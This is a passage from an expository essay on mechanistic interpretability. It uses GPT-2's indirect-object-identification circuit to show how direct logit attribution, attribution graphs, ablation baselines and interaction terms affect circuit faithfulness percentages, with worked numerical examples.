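Northcott also rejects Sober's distinction between two questions. In his view, the gravity example only seems different because zero gravity is such an obvious alternative, and we could equally well compare the Earth's gravity with the Moon's. This reply works for forces but is harder to apply to the height particles. To recover the 50 cm that Jane's diet contributed, Northcott would have to compare her with a girl whose diet supplies no particles but whose genes still release 120, which holds fixed something the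 diet itself affects. A cause's contribution is then the difference it makes when we prevent it from influencing the other causes. Interpretability researchers calculate contributions in a transformer this way.

### Direct logit attribution

Transformer components meet Sober's condition much better than genes and environments do, because they all write into the same residual stream. Let c1, c2, …, cn be the vectors written at the last token position, including the token's starting vector, and let x be their sum. The last normalization step subtracts the average of x's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation σ, and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The model then computes each possible next token's logit as the dot product of the result with that token's output vector.

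For a logit difference, we need only one direction d, the output vector of the right answer minus that of the wrong answer. Subtracting an average and multiplying by fixed weights are linear operations, so we can build them into d. Apart from a constant that comes from the model's bias terms,

logit difference = d·x / σ = d·c1 / σ + d·c2 / σ + … + d·cn / σ.

If we treat σ as a fixed number, each term is one component's direct contribution, and the terms add up to the whole score. This method is called direct logit attribution. In an invented example with σ = 2, a name mover and a negative name mover (a head that lowers the score of the correct name) might contribute as follows.

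| Component | d·c | Direct contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 10 | 5 | 125% |
| Negative name mover | −6 | −3 | −75% |
| All other components | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 100% |

The name mover's share exceeds 100 percent because the negative head cancels part of what it wrote. Shares of a physical force can also exceed 100 percent. If an engine pushes a cart forward with 5 newtons and friction pushes back with 3, the engine supplies 250 percent of the net force. But the percentage depends heavily on how much cancels, so the contributions themselves are more informative than the shares. If the negative head had a d·c of −13 instead of −6, the logit difference would be 0.5 and the name mover's share would be 1,000 percent, although its contribution would still be 5.

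These contributions are local in Sober's sense, because a researcher can calculate them from one run on one prompt without ablating anything. Interaction doesn't prevent the calculation. A name mover's output depends on the S-inhibition heads, just as the output of Jane's genes depends on her diet, but we can still measure what the name mover wrote. So Lewontin's argument does not rule out every division of a behavior among components.

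### Limits of direct contributions

The calculation treats σ as fixed, but σ is the standard deviation of the whole stream, so every component can affect it. Suppose the other components in the table include an MLP layer that writes a large vector with d·c = 0, so its direct contribution is 0. If a researcher deletes that vector from the final stream and σ falls from 2 to 1.6, the logit difference rises from 4 to 8 / 1.6 = 5. The MLP layer had been lowering the logit difference by increasing σ, which made the other components' contributions smaller.

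This problem can be large in practice. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared direct logit attribution with the measured direct effect, which is the change in the output after subtracting a head's vector from the final stream and recalculating σ. In the original GPT-2, the two differed on average by 49 percent of the size of the effect, while in a version without normalization they agreed exactly. However, most transformers do normalize, and the effects measured by recalculating σ need not add up to the score.

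The additive currency also applies only to logits, not to probabilities. Suppose a model choosing between two answers starts at a logit difference of 0, and three successive layers each add 2. The first layer raises the probability of the favored answer by 38 percentage points, the second by 10 and the third by less than 2. *IG-Lens* (2026) divides a probability exactly among layers by crediting each with the change as its output is added to the running sum. The shares therefore depend on the order of the layers, and the third layer would have received the 38 points if it had come first. Layers have a fixed order, but the heads within a layer run in parallel and so have no such order.

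Some components write to the stream only to remove what others wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) identified heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently erase the output of earlier heads, perhaps to free space in the stream. If an early head adds 3 to the logit difference and a later head erases it, direct logit attribution assigns them 3 and −3, so both look important. But ablating the early head may leave the logit difference unchanged, because the later head then has nothing to erase.

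Direct logit attribution's most serious omission is the effect of components that, like the reader heads described earlier, work mainly through others. Suppose the S-inhibition heads write nothing in the direction d, and that without them the name mover would copy both names equally and contribute 0 instead of 5. They then make a difference of 5 even though their direct contribution is 0. Direct logit attribution gives them no credit, just as counting the bricks in Lewontin's wall gives none to the man who mixes the mortar. It can be used to answer Sober's question about contributions, but only for the last step of the computation.

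### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to extend the same kind of sum to earlier steps using attribution graphs, which show how the parts of a model's computation feed one another on a single prompt. They first trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers. It has millions of units called features. Only a small number are active at a time, and many respond to something recognizable, such as a word or a sport. Each feature takes a weighted sum of what it reads from the stream. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the feature passes it on to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers. Otherwise it outputs 0.

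For a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues then fix the attention weights and the normalization denominators at their values from the model's actual run. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder fails to reproduce an MLP layer's output. With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt. Because the nonlinear steps between features are now fixed, the effect of one feature on another is its activity times a fixed weight. These effects are the edges of the graph, and the edges into a feature add up to its weighted sum.

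The thresholds remain nonlinear, so an edge's share can still differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 3 and receives edges of 5, −3 and 2, which add up to 4. The edge of 2 supplies 50 percent of the sum, but removing it would lower the sum to 2, below the threshold, and the feature would lose all of its output.

Ameisen and colleagues rank features by their influence on the final answer. They replace the edges with their absolute values, rescale those leading into each feature to sum to 1, multiply along every path to the output, and add up the paths. They use these influences to calculate two scores for a graph. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important features comes from other features or the prompt rather than error terms. The stricter replacement score measures how much of the influence on the answer traces back to the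 prompt. A representative graph from an 18-layer model scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. When each layer had a separate transcoder, which makes paths longer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Errors accumulate along a path, so if 80 percent of the input is accounted for at each step, only 64 percent is accounted for after two steps and 51 percent after three.

These scores measure how much of the substitute's computation the features cover, not whether the model computes its answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by disturbing features. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first in the model. In a broader test, disturbances had similar effects in the substitute and the model one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction).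 The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalization is one reason the effects diverged so much in size.

They kept the attention weights fixed in the tests as well as in the graphs, so the tests could not reveal errors caused by fixing them. Fixing the weights matters most when the model's answer depends mainly on where it attends. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph omits how the model recognized 1945 as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

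Attention is difficult to include because a head's attention to a word depends on the product of a query, which comes from the attending position, and a key, which comes from the position it may attend to. If the query is 3 and the key is 4, the product is 12, and neither factor supplied a definite part of the 12. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the product can naturally be assigned to pairs of features, one from the query side and one from the key side, although the number of pairs grows quadratically. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later explained attention patterns through interactions between features and added this information to the graphs. This recovers part of what the fixed weights had left out, but it doesn't give each feature a separate share.

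The graphs also omit inactive features by default. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to decline to answer, and features for well-known people suppress those features. When this suppression succeeds, the suppressed features do not appear in the graph, even though the model might have declined to answer if they had been active.

### A linear graph without a trained substitute

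Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, obtain a similar graph from the original model without training a transcoder. They describe every head and MLP layer as a weighted sum of values. A head's weights are its attention to each position, and an MLP layer's weights are the activities of its neurons. They hold these weights at their levels from the run. Their procedure starts from the direct contributions to the logit and passes each component's credit back to the earlier components that built its weights and values, until all the credit reaches the prompt.

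Unlike the original attribution graphs, this method also gives credit for directing a head's attention. It divides a head's credit equally among three branches: the query, the key and the values that the head copies. The equal division is a convention that ensures the query and the key each get some credit for their product, but nothing in the run shows that each branch supplied a third of the head's output.

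When positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, dividing each by their sum produces very large shares, which grow at every step back through the network. Chen and colleagues therefore never divide by less than 80 percent of the sum of the absolute values. For the earlier example of inputs 5, −3 and 2, they would divide by 8 instead of the sum, 4. The three ways of assigning credit therefore give different percentages for the same inputs.

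| Method | Input of 5 | Input of −3 | Input of 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the sum | 125% | −75% | 50% | 100% |
| Ameisen and colleagues' influence | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| Chen and colleagues' credit | 62.5% | −37.5% | 25% | 50% |

The first method keeps the signs and the total, but its shares can become arbitrarily large. The second avoids this by counting suppression as positive influence. The third avoids it by limiting the divisor, but loses half of the credit. Chen and colleagues' method depends on this limit. In a test of whether the credited words mattered to GPT-2 small's predictions, their scores beat chance on all 15 prompts with the limit and on about half of them without it.

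The graph's connection strengths predict the results of ablations. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues removed a component's output from what later attention or MLP layers read, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between connection strength and damage averaged 0.72 to 0.96, depending on the model and the type of layer. Like the 0.72 correlation for attribution graphs, this supports using the scores to rank connections, but not as percentages. On the IOI task, the method also recovered the connection from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries. An S-inhibition head was typically the strongest source when the first layer's heads were excluded from the ranking.

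The first layer's heads make it hard to read the credit as responsibility for the task. Chen and colleagues traced the name movers' inputs on 100 IOI prompts and on matching controls in which no name repeats. Head 8 in layer 0, which has no part in the IOI circuit, received 13.3 percent of the credit on the IOI prompts and 13.6 percent on the controls. Head 6 in layer 8, an S-inhibition head, received 1.5 percent on the IOI prompts and 0.6 percent on the controls. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first layer acts like a constant that the model adds regardless of the task.

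Both heads contributed to the name movers' output, and the method measures their contributions from each run separately. But to identify which contributions were related to the repeated name, Chen and colleagues had to compare the runs with an alternative, as Northcott's measure requires. They could not make this comparison for another task, in which GPT-2 small completes a year with a later one, because they had no matching control prompts.

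## How circuit faithfulness percentages are computed and what changes them

Researchers usually score a whole circuit by ablating the rest of the model, not by adding up direct contributions. The 87 percent faithfulness that Wang and colleagues report for the IOI circuit depends on what they ablate and how they average.

### Calculating the 87 percent

The circuit's 26 heads belong to it only at particular token positions. For example, a name mover belongs to the circuit at the last token, "to", but not at "store". Wang and colleagues therefore treat each head-position pair as a separate component. They ablate every pair outside the circuit, which leaves only 1.1 percent of all pairs working.

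Wang and colleagues use a baseline averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They calculate it separately for each of their 15 templates, because a position that holds a verb in one template may hold a noun in another. They don't ablate any MLP layers, so the circuit's score includes whatever those layers contribute. That contribution is essential, because the model can't do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are ablated.

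With these ablations, the average logit difference is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so v(C) is 3.10, or 87 percent of the full model's value.

Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit that came even closer to the full model, with an average that differed by only 0.1, or 3 percent. The heads it omits include the backup heads and two heads, the negative name movers, that are known to lower the score of the right answer. The researchers still prefer the larger circuit, even though it is less faithful, because the smaller one matches the full model less well when they also ablate some of the circuit's own heads.

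### Subtracting the score of the fully ablated model

The ratio v(C) / v(all) takes a score of 0 as the starting point. Many researchers subtract v(none) first:

faithfulness = (v(C) − v(none)) / (v(all) − v(none)).

An empty circuit then scores 0 percent by construction. This change should make almost no difference to the 87 percent, because v(none) should be about 0. If every head outputs its template average, the last position receives no information about the names in the sentence. The right and wrong names come from the same list, so their logits should be equal on average.

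With other baselines, the two formulas can give very different results. Suppose a researcher ablates components by replacing their outputs with those from a sentence in which the other name is correct. With everything ablated, the model gives the other name, so v(all) might be 4 and v(none) might be −4. A circuit that scores 0 favors neither name, and its faithfulness is 0 percent without subtracting v(none) and 50 percent with the subtraction.

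Miller and colleagues found a similar effect in a circuit that Pythia 2.8B uses to recall which of three sports an athlete plays. When they ablated the whole model with averages, its accuracy was about 33 percent, the same as guessing. When they instead used outputs from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0 percent, because those outputs carried evidence for a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0 percent with this baseline, but its discoverers had only wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport, not to find everything the model needs for the task.

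### Six choices in an ablation test

Miller and colleagues list six choices a researcher makes when testing a circuit. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

| Choice | Wang and colleagues' test | Some alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Attention heads | Layers, neurons, features |
| What to ablate | Whole components | Single connections, or paths from input to output |
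| Baseline | Average over other prompts | Zeros, random noise, output on one other prompt |
| Token positions | Each position separately | All positions together |
| Direction | Ablate outputs in a clean run | Restore clean outputs in a corrupted run |
| Set | Everything outside the circuit | The circuit itself |

Ablating a component changes the output that every later component receives from it. Ablating a connection is a more specific test because it changes that output for only one later component.

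The direction and the set together determine what a good circuit should do. Ablating everything outside the circuit should preserve the behavior, and ablating the circuit should destroy it. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit should bring the behavior back, and restoring everything else should not. Ablating the rest of the model and restoring the circuit both test whether the circuit is sufficient, but they aren't equivalent. When the circuit's clean outputs are copied into a corrupted run, components outside the circuit can receive those outputs as input and help produce the answer. When everything outside the circuit is ablated in a clean run, information from the prompt can reach the answer only through the circuit.

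Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit, varying three of the choices. Ablating connections instead of whole components gave substantially higher scores. Using outputs on single prompts instead of averages gave lower scores, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole components. Ablating without regard to token position also lowered the scores. Some combinations gave scores above 100 percent, meaning the circuit favored the right name over the wrong one by a larger margin than the full model did. Others gave scores below 0, meaning the circuit scored the wrong name higher.

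Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so ablating the other connections, position by position, tests their hypothesis most directly. The median score in this test was well over 100 percent. Miller and colleagues argue that results like these would have made Wang and colleagues less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different connections.

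Wang and colleagues used about seven sentences per template to calculate each average. Faithfulness scores rose steadily as Miller and colleagues used more. Scores were also higher for sentences that mention the repeated name first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", than for sentences that mention it second.

### Averages and individual prompts

The order of averaging and dividing affects the result. Wang and colleagues average the logit differences over all prompts, then divide the circuit's average by the full model's. One could also calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 6 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 2. The averages are 3.5 and 3, so the first method gives 86 percent. The percentages for the individual prompts are 67 and 200, so the second method gives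 133 percent.

The second method gives great weight to prompts on which the full model's logit for the right name is barely higher than for the wrong one. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit scores 20,000 percent on that prompt. Miller and colleagues found several prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and the second method gave the IOI circuit substantially higher scores overall.

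Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between ordinary prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. In an extreme case, a circuit could score 150 percent on half of the prompts and 24 percent on the rest. If the full model's logit difference were the same on every prompt, the circuit would average 87 percent by either method, even though it would not be close to the full model on any prompt. They therefore recommend evaluating the worst case as well as the average.

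### How the baseline changes the task

Miller and colleagues examined whether these discrepancies are errors in measuring one true circuit. They used tiny transformers whose weights are compiled from a short program instead of learned in training, so a researcher can read the program to learn exactly what each connection does.

One of these models outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". A connection from the input to one of its attention heads carries several kinds of information, but the head uses only the positions of the characters, which are the same in every prompt. If a researcher replaces this signal with the one from another prompt, the head still receives the same position information and the output doesn't change, so the connection counts as unnecessary. Replacing the signal with zeros removes the position information and changes the output,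 so under this method the connection counts as part of the circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tested three automatic methods for finding circuits, treating the circuit required under zero ablation as the correct one. None of the methods fully recovered that circuit, but all three used or approximated a different kind of ablation, replacement with outputs from other prompts. Miller and colleagues adjusted two of the methods to ablate connections and compared the results of all three with the circuit required under replacement, which each method recovered perfectly.

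Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task." In IOI, for example, Wang and colleagues replace activations outside the circuit with averages, which preserve the information that the next word should be a name. If those activations are set to zero instead, the circuit must also supply that information.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives another example. If a researcher takes the replacement outputs from a sentence with a random name in place of one of the originals, she tests whether the circuit ranks the right name above a random one, which is different from testing whether it can produce the right name. The paper adds that the choice of score also defines the task.

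Some baselines may still be better than others. *Causal scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal from Redwood Research for testing hypotheses about circuits, argues in its appendix for using outputs from randomly chosen prompts. A component may never output its average or a vector of zeros, so later components may react unpredictably to either. Suppose a model estimates a quantity, and its estimates happen to rise when an irrelevant component outputs its average. Ablating the component with its average will then make it look useful on prompts where the model already guesses too high, and harmful on prompts where the model guesses too low. Outputs from random prompts avoid this problem, but the researcher still has to choose which prompts to draw from, and that choice determines which information the ablation preserves.

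### A common benchmark

Mueller and colleagues created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods for finding circuits under the same conditions. They assign every test prompt a fixed replacement prompt and use the faithfulness formula that subtracts v(none). They also test each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's connections to all of them, so the result does not depend on one arbitrary cutoff.

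They summarize the resulting curve of faithfulness against circuit size with two measures, because researchers had been using faithfulness for two purposes. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, where higher is better. It rewards finding components that help the model perform the task. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 100 percent, where 0 is best. It rewards circuits that match the full model, including its weaknesses. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends CMD for explaining the full algorithm behind a behavior and CPR for finding what makes the model perform well.

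The two measures can rank methods differently. If one method's circuits score 120 percent at nearly every size and another's score 100 percent, the first has the better CPR (about 1.2 against 1) but the worse CMD (about 0.2 against 0).

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticizes CMD for penalizing some correct results. If a method correctly ranks the negative name movers among the most influential heads and includes them in its smallest circuits, those circuits may score far below 100 percent because these heads lower the logit difference. The low scores worsen the method's CMD.

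The baseline used to find a circuit can affect its score even when the test is standardized. Mueller and colleagues always evaluate circuits using replacement prompts, but a method may use another baseline to find them. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a fast approximation called edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it ranked connections using replacement prompts, and 0.29 when it used averages. Random circuits had a CMD of 0.75. Mueller and colleagues expected replacement prompts to do better because they make the conditions for finding circuits similar to those of the test.

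Measuring each connection's effect exactly did not guarantee a faithful circuit either. The exact method had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where the approximation scored 0.15. Because the exact method was so slow, Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may partly explain the result. They also note that the effects of ablating connections one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

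### Variation between discovered circuits

A circuit also depends on the sample of prompts used to find it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) calculated the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small separately for each prompt. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. When the effects were estimated with edge attribution patching instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

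To measure how much this affects the circuits, Méloux and colleagues randomly resampled the prompts 100 times and ran the whole discovery procedure on each new set. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. This overlap averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks. At that level, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Méloux and colleagues suggest 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

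Changing the settings of the discovery method could have an even larger effect. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct completes a year with a later one, one combination of settings produced a circuit of 28 connections and another produced one of 10. The circuits shared only 3 connections, an overlap of 0.086. Yet their answers differed from the full model's on nearly the same proportion of prompts, 19 and 20 percent.

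Circuits with such differences may still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one task, in which the model sees a sequence of words, then some unrelated words, then the start of the first sequence again, and has to continue it. They grouped the words by how common they were in the training data and extracted circuits for each group. Average overlap between circuits from different groups was 0.76 in the smallest model but 0.37 in the largest. But in the four larger models, the connections found in most of the groups were enough to recover at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

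It is particularly hard to assign a share of responsibility to the connections found in only one group. Alone, they had 0 percent accuracy. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the connections found in every group, accuracy rose by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model. The increase was almost as large for words from the other groups, so these connections were not specialized for common or rare words.

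Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the common practice of keeping all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Miller and colleagues had found the opposite pattern for the IOI circuit, which scored higher when they ablated individual connections than when they ablated whole components. The two studies used different circuits and scores, but their results suggest that no general correction can convert one kind of percentage into the other.

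### Why recovered loss is not recovered capability

Some researchers apply the faithfulness formula to a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p, the loss is −ln p, so confident mistakes are very costly. In causal scrubbing, researchers replace parts of a model's computation with outputs from other inputs that should make no difference if their hypothesis is correct. They then calculate the percentage of loss recovered:

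(randomized loss − loss after replacement) / (randomized loss − original loss).

The randomized loss is the model's loss when the correct answers are shuffled among the prompts. It is higher than the loss of a sensible guess made without any information, because the model is still confident but often wrong. A circuit can therefore have a high faithfulness percentage and still make very poor predictions.

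Suppose a model chooses between two equally common answers and always gives the right one a probability of 99.9 percent. Its loss is 0.001. After shuffling, its answer is wrong half of the time and the loss is 3.45. If replacing part of the model raises the loss to 0.9, the percentage recovered is (3.45 − 0.9) / (3.45 − 0.001), or 74 percent. But giving both answers a probability of 50 percent would produce a loss of only 0.69. With that uninformed guess as the baseline, the same loss of 0.9 would score −30 percent. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* acknowledges that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction" and treats it as an aid to comparing losses.

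Even with a sensible starting point, equal reductions in loss may not be equally hard to achieve. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) made an early attempt to address this problem. It studied sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct a model's activations from a small number of active features, for GPT-2 small and GPT-4. It measured the model's loss after inserting a reconstruction, then calculated how much training compute would produce a model with that loss.

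Suppose, for example, that a model has a loss of 2 and that a model trained with a tenth of the compute has a loss of 2.24. Ablating one layer's output raises the first model's loss to 8, and replacing that output with the autoencoder's reconstruction gives 2.24. The autoencoder then recovers (8 − 2.24) / (8 − 2), or 96 percent of the loss, but the resulting model predicts only as well as one trained with 10 percent of the compute. Neither percentage is a share of capability, because a model trained with a tenth of the compute may keep most of the original model's abilities and lose a few completely, and two models with the same loss may have different abilities.

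The percentage of variance that an autoencoder explains can be misleading for a similar reason. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96 percent of the variance in its activations. The score was this high mostly because about 99.9 percent of the variance lay along a single direction, which the autoencoders reconstructed almost perfectly. They failed to explain 33 percent of the variance in all the other directions combined.

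### Percentages with a stated protocol

A faithfulness percentage is still well defined if the researcher states the full protocol. The 87 percent comes from comparing two average logit differences on a specified set of sentences, one from the intact model and one from a model in which specified outputs replace those of every head outside the circuit at every position. Other researchers can repeat this measurement and use it to compare circuits. Miller and colleagues recommend describing the procedure precisely, and Mueller and colleagues' benchmark lets researchers make such comparisons across many methods.

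Like Freese's defense of heritability as an estimate about one population, this defense limits what the number covers. The 87 percent describes the circuit together with the prompts, the baseline and the rest of the protocol, so another reasonable protocol may give 60 or 130 percent without any of these figures being wrong. Claiming that the circuit explains most of the behavior in general would require showing that its score stays high under other reasonable protocols, and the IOI circuit's score does not stay high.

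Even when the protocol is stated, the percentage also isn't the circuit's share of responsibility. The remaining 13 percent is the performance lost when the other heads are removed. As in the two-component systems earlier, that loss doesn't show how well those heads would perform without the circuit.

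## Measuring interactions between components in activation patching

Researchers can measure how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the model by using patching both to remove the component and to restore it. In a system of two components, the loss from removing one equals the gain from restoring it plus the interaction between the two. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the same equation holds for any attention head or MLP layer in a transformer if everything that bypasses it is treated as the second component.

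### Four runs of the model

Layers add their outputs to the residual stream, so information always has a way around any single component. The bypass of a head consists of the stream that enters its layer and the outputs of the other heads in that layer. Later layers read the sum of the head's output and the bypass. Each of the two can come from the clean run or the corrupted run, which gives four possible scores. Let Y(clean, corrupted) be the score when the component's output is clean and its bypass is corrupted, and so on. Then

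- gain on restoration = Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)
- loss on removal = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean).

Subtracting the gain from the loss leaves

Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, clean) + Y(corrupted, corrupted),

which is the interaction between the component and its bypass. In the synergistic system from the first section, A's loss of 9 is its gain of 4 plus the interaction of 5.

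This result follows from simple algebra, but it affects how we should read many published results, because most studies patch corrupted outputs into a clean run and treat the loss as the component's own effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the loss also includes the whole interaction, which can be much larger than the gain. They measured both for every head in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, using corrupted prompts with different names and no repetition.

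| Head | Role | Gain | Loss | Interaction | Rank by gain | Rank by loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 | 2 | 142 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 | 133 | 1 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 | 19 | 2 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 | 144 | 144 |

The S-inhibition head has the largest loss of all 144 heads but almost no gain. It steers the name movers away from the repeated name. In a corrupted run with other names, the name movers have no "Mary" to copy, so steering them achieves nothing. Name movers have large gains because their clean outputs already contain "Mary". These are averages over prompts, and for 22 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, the standard deviation of the gain was larger than the average gain.

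The name movers' large gains also depend on patching in an output from the clean run. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) instead let each working head compute its own output and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages. They tested all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI heads. Head 9 in layer 9 lowered the score by 0.05 when it was the only one of the ten working, whereas patching in its clean output had raised the score by 2.575.

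### Why interactions arise

The interaction depends on how much the component and its bypass change between the two prompts, and on how curved the later computation is. Let δM be the change in the component's output, δB the change in its bypass, and Ψ the function that turns the residual stream into the final score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

interaction = δMᵀ H δB,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the streams in the four runs. To derive this, we can move the component's output gradually from corrupted to clean and add up the slope of the score along the way. This gives the gain if the bypass is corrupted and the loss if it is clean. The two differ only if the slope changes as the bypass changes, and second derivatives measure how fast a slope changes. It follows that

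|interaction| ≤ (length of δM) × (length of δB) × (maximum curvature).

For example, suppose the score is the product of one number from the component and one from the bypass, much as attention depends on the product of a query and a key. If the component's number rises from 0 to 2 and the bypass's from 0 to 3, the score is 6 when both are clean and 0 otherwise. The interaction is therefore 6, which equals the product of the two changes (2 × 3) multiplied by the curvature, 1.

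The interaction is therefore 0 if either the component's output or the bypass is the same in both runs. It is also 0 if the later computation adds the two effects together, as any linear function does. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the outputs of six IOI heads from clean to corrupted, the interactions grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

The bound helps explain when interactions are small but is hard to use for estimating them. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, wrote the interaction between components in two different layers as a similar integral of second derivatives. Bounding this interaction requires knowing how strongly attention heads respond to changes in their input. Khemais calculated an upper limit on this response from the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The limit held at every point tested, but it was typically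 about 170,000 times the estimated response, and the excess may multiply over several layers.

Measuring the interaction is much easier. Khemais ablated one head and one MLP layer, separately and together, in each of three IOI circuits in the same model. The joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by 7, 12 and 33 percent of their combined size.

### Agreement between gains and losses

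Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in several models by gain and by loss. The rankings agreed almost perfectly on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

| Task | Change in the corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
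| Greater-Than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Other names replace all the names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Other names replace all the names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the Greater-Than task, the model should complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" so that the second year is later than the first.

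The curvature formula explains part of this pattern. When two prompts differ by one word, components and their bypasses change little, so interactions are small. This also explains why an early study of gender bias, which swapped only pronouns, found similar gains and losses and assumed that there were no interactions.

Choosing similar prompts doesn't necessarily give a better measurement. If the two names in an IOI prompt trade places, the corrupted prompt still contains a repeated name, so the induction heads carry less of a difference between the prompts. None of the circuit's four induction heads then ranks in the top 26 by loss, whereas one ranks second when the names are entirely different. Changing less of the prompt reduces the interactions partly because it tests less of the mechanism.

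### Interactions in compiled programs

Interactions are rare in the small transformers that researchers compile from short programs to test methods for finding circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 programs compiled with a tool called Tracr. In 99 of them, no component had an interaction larger than 0.00001 on any input. In the other 30, the interaction was 0 in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

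Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only if an operation combines the patched variable with something else that differs between the prompts, for example by comparing two counts. A method that performs well on these programs has therefore mostly been tested where gains and losses are equal, and it may do worse on trained models.

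Whether a compiled program looks additive also depends on how the researcher divides it into components. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) compiled programs that detect an "A" followed by a "B". The compiler creates a variable that records whether this pattern has occurred. If that variable counts as a component, the output is a sum of the components' effects. Erramilli then used only the variables computed before it, such as "the previous token is A" and "the current token is B". The sum of their separate effects explained only about half of the variation in the detector's value, but including products of pairs of variables explained all of it. The program was the same in both cases, so an interaction can disappear when a researcher chooses a component that already contains its result.

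### Interactions within sets of components

Researchers often ablate components in sets, so they also need to know how the members of a set interact. With three components, we can build up the score from the fully ablated system:

v(ABC) = v(none) + three gains + three pairwise interactions + one three-way interaction.

The pairwise interactions use the same formula as before, with the third component ablated. The three-way interaction is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the individual effects and the pairwise interactions. The number of terms grows quickly with the number of components. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 325 pairs and 2,600 triples.

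Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the corresponding expansion for removing components from an intact model. For two components,

loss of A and B together = loss of A + loss of B − interaction of A and B,

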